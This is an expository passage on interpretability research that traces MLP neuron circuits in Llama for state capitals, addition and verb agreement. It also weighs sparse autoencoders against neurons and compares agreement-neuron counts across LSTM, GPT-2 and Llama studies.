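Arora and colleagues used RelP with a baseline of zero and kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined scores of the five likeliest next words. They excluded 12 neurons that were active in every dataset they tried. This left 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups by hand:

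| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| The word "capital" | 6 |
| The word "state" | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Answering with a capital | 4 |
| Answering "Austin" | 3 |

Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 could change the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the Texas group was suppressed, for example, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

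This evidence comes from a single question, which the researchers used both to select the neurons and to test the groups. They also chose the factor for each group separately and selected the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense. The groups show that this answer can be explained in a readable way, but they include less than a tenth of the traced neurons.

One of these local findings has wider support. In the group for answering with a capital, the neuron with the highest attribution score is in layer 23. The researchers also rescaled this neuron on 50 questions, and doing so could usually switch the answer from the capital to the state. A neuron that mattered only for Dallas or Austin would not have had this effect on the other questions, so the result supports a global claim about questions of this form. The other 22 neurons, and questions about the capitals of countries,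 would need separate tests.

Arora and colleagues studied addition in the same model, starting from all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each last digit of the answer, they looked for neurons whose attribution scores separated the sums ending in that digit from the rest. They measured this by the probability that a random sum ending in the digit has a higher score than a random sum that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and either 0 or 1 is perfect separation. Every digit had at least one neuron above 0.9, and between 2 and 11 neurons that were above 0.8 or below 0.2.

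As a check, they repeated the search with remainders after division by other numbers. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the values stayed between about 0.4 and 0.6. This makes it unlikely that the digit neurons turned up by chance because many candidates were searched.

One neuron separated sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, with a value of 0.999. Its attribution, apparently a share of the total output score, averaged 2.4% on sums ending in 1 and 0.04% on the others. A single neuron can therefore identify a concept reliably while contributing only a small part of the answer.

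### The case for sparse autoencoders

That neuron's automatic description is about the word "and" in lists and doesn't mention arithmetic. Similarly, one neuron in the agreement circuit responds to plural subjects in English and, with the opposite sign, to what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A neuron can therefore belong to a small circuit and still be hard to interpret.

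This is the main argument for SAEs that the agreement result does not refute. An SAE is meant to separate the concepts that a neuron mixes, and *The Knowledge Microscope* found that, for facts, SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons.

Arora and colleagues object that SAE features only approximate the model's activations, leaving an error that is difficult to interpret. They add that one concept can split into several features, and that a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one takes over. Researchers also have to train an SAE before using it, and applying SAEs throughout a model's training adds further work. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new feature method with MLP neurons before assuming it is an improvement.

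They acknowledge that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better descriptions and systematic ways to group neurons, which would replace the manual sorting in the Dallas example.

Another option is to train the model so that its neurons are easier to read, as Gao and colleagues (2025) did in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, which leaves each neuron with few connections and produces smaller, less entangled circuits. Because these models were specially trained, the results don't show how many neurons carry a concept in an ordinary model such as Llama. Arora and colleagues speculate that ordinary models may be moving in a similar direction, because gated MLP blocks might store more features without using more neurons at a time. Mixture-of-experts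 models enforce a kind of sparsity directly by sending each input through only some of their MLP blocks.

### Number agreement from LSTMs to Llama

Verb agreement is the only concept for which we can follow neuron counts across all three generations of model:

| Model | Unit | Rule for counting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2019 | 1,300 LSTM units | Removing the unit alone lowers accuracy by at least ten points on some test | 2 units |
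| GPT-2 medium, 2022 | Dimensions of layer outputs | Swapping the group matches the effect of changing the subject | 17.5% of dimensions |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 | MLP neurons, counted once per word position | The group preserves nearly all of the preference for the correct verb | About 200 |

The three studies measured different things, so their counts do not show that a concept was concentrated in LSTMs, spread out in GPT-2 and concentrated again in Llama. The LSTM count includes only units that the network cannot do without. It leaves out the ten short-range number units, none of which mattered much alone, and the units that track sentence structure. The Llama count includes every neuron needed to reproduce the behaviour, even if removing that neuron alone would change nothing. The GPT-2 count uses output dimensions. When Arora and colleagues compared output dimensions with MLP neurons in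 Llama, the circuits made of output dimensions were about 100 times larger.

The same network can have zero, one or nine agreement neurons, depending on the rule used to count them. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the logit difference between the correct and the wrong verb, for a total of 5. Removing any one leaves a difference of 4.5, so the correct verb still has the higher logit and the LSTM rule would count no neurons. Reaching 90% faithfulness takes nine neurons. If the circuit only has to give the correct verb the higher logit, one is enough.

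A proper comparison of the generations would apply the same rule to corresponding units in all three models, such as MLP neurons in GPT-2 and Llama and hidden-state units in the LSTM. The repeated experiments on Gemma 2 come closest, since they used the same sentences and scores as the Llama study. They suggest that small agreement circuits are not unique to Llama, but they don't compare generations, because all of these models are recent transformers with gated MLP blocks.
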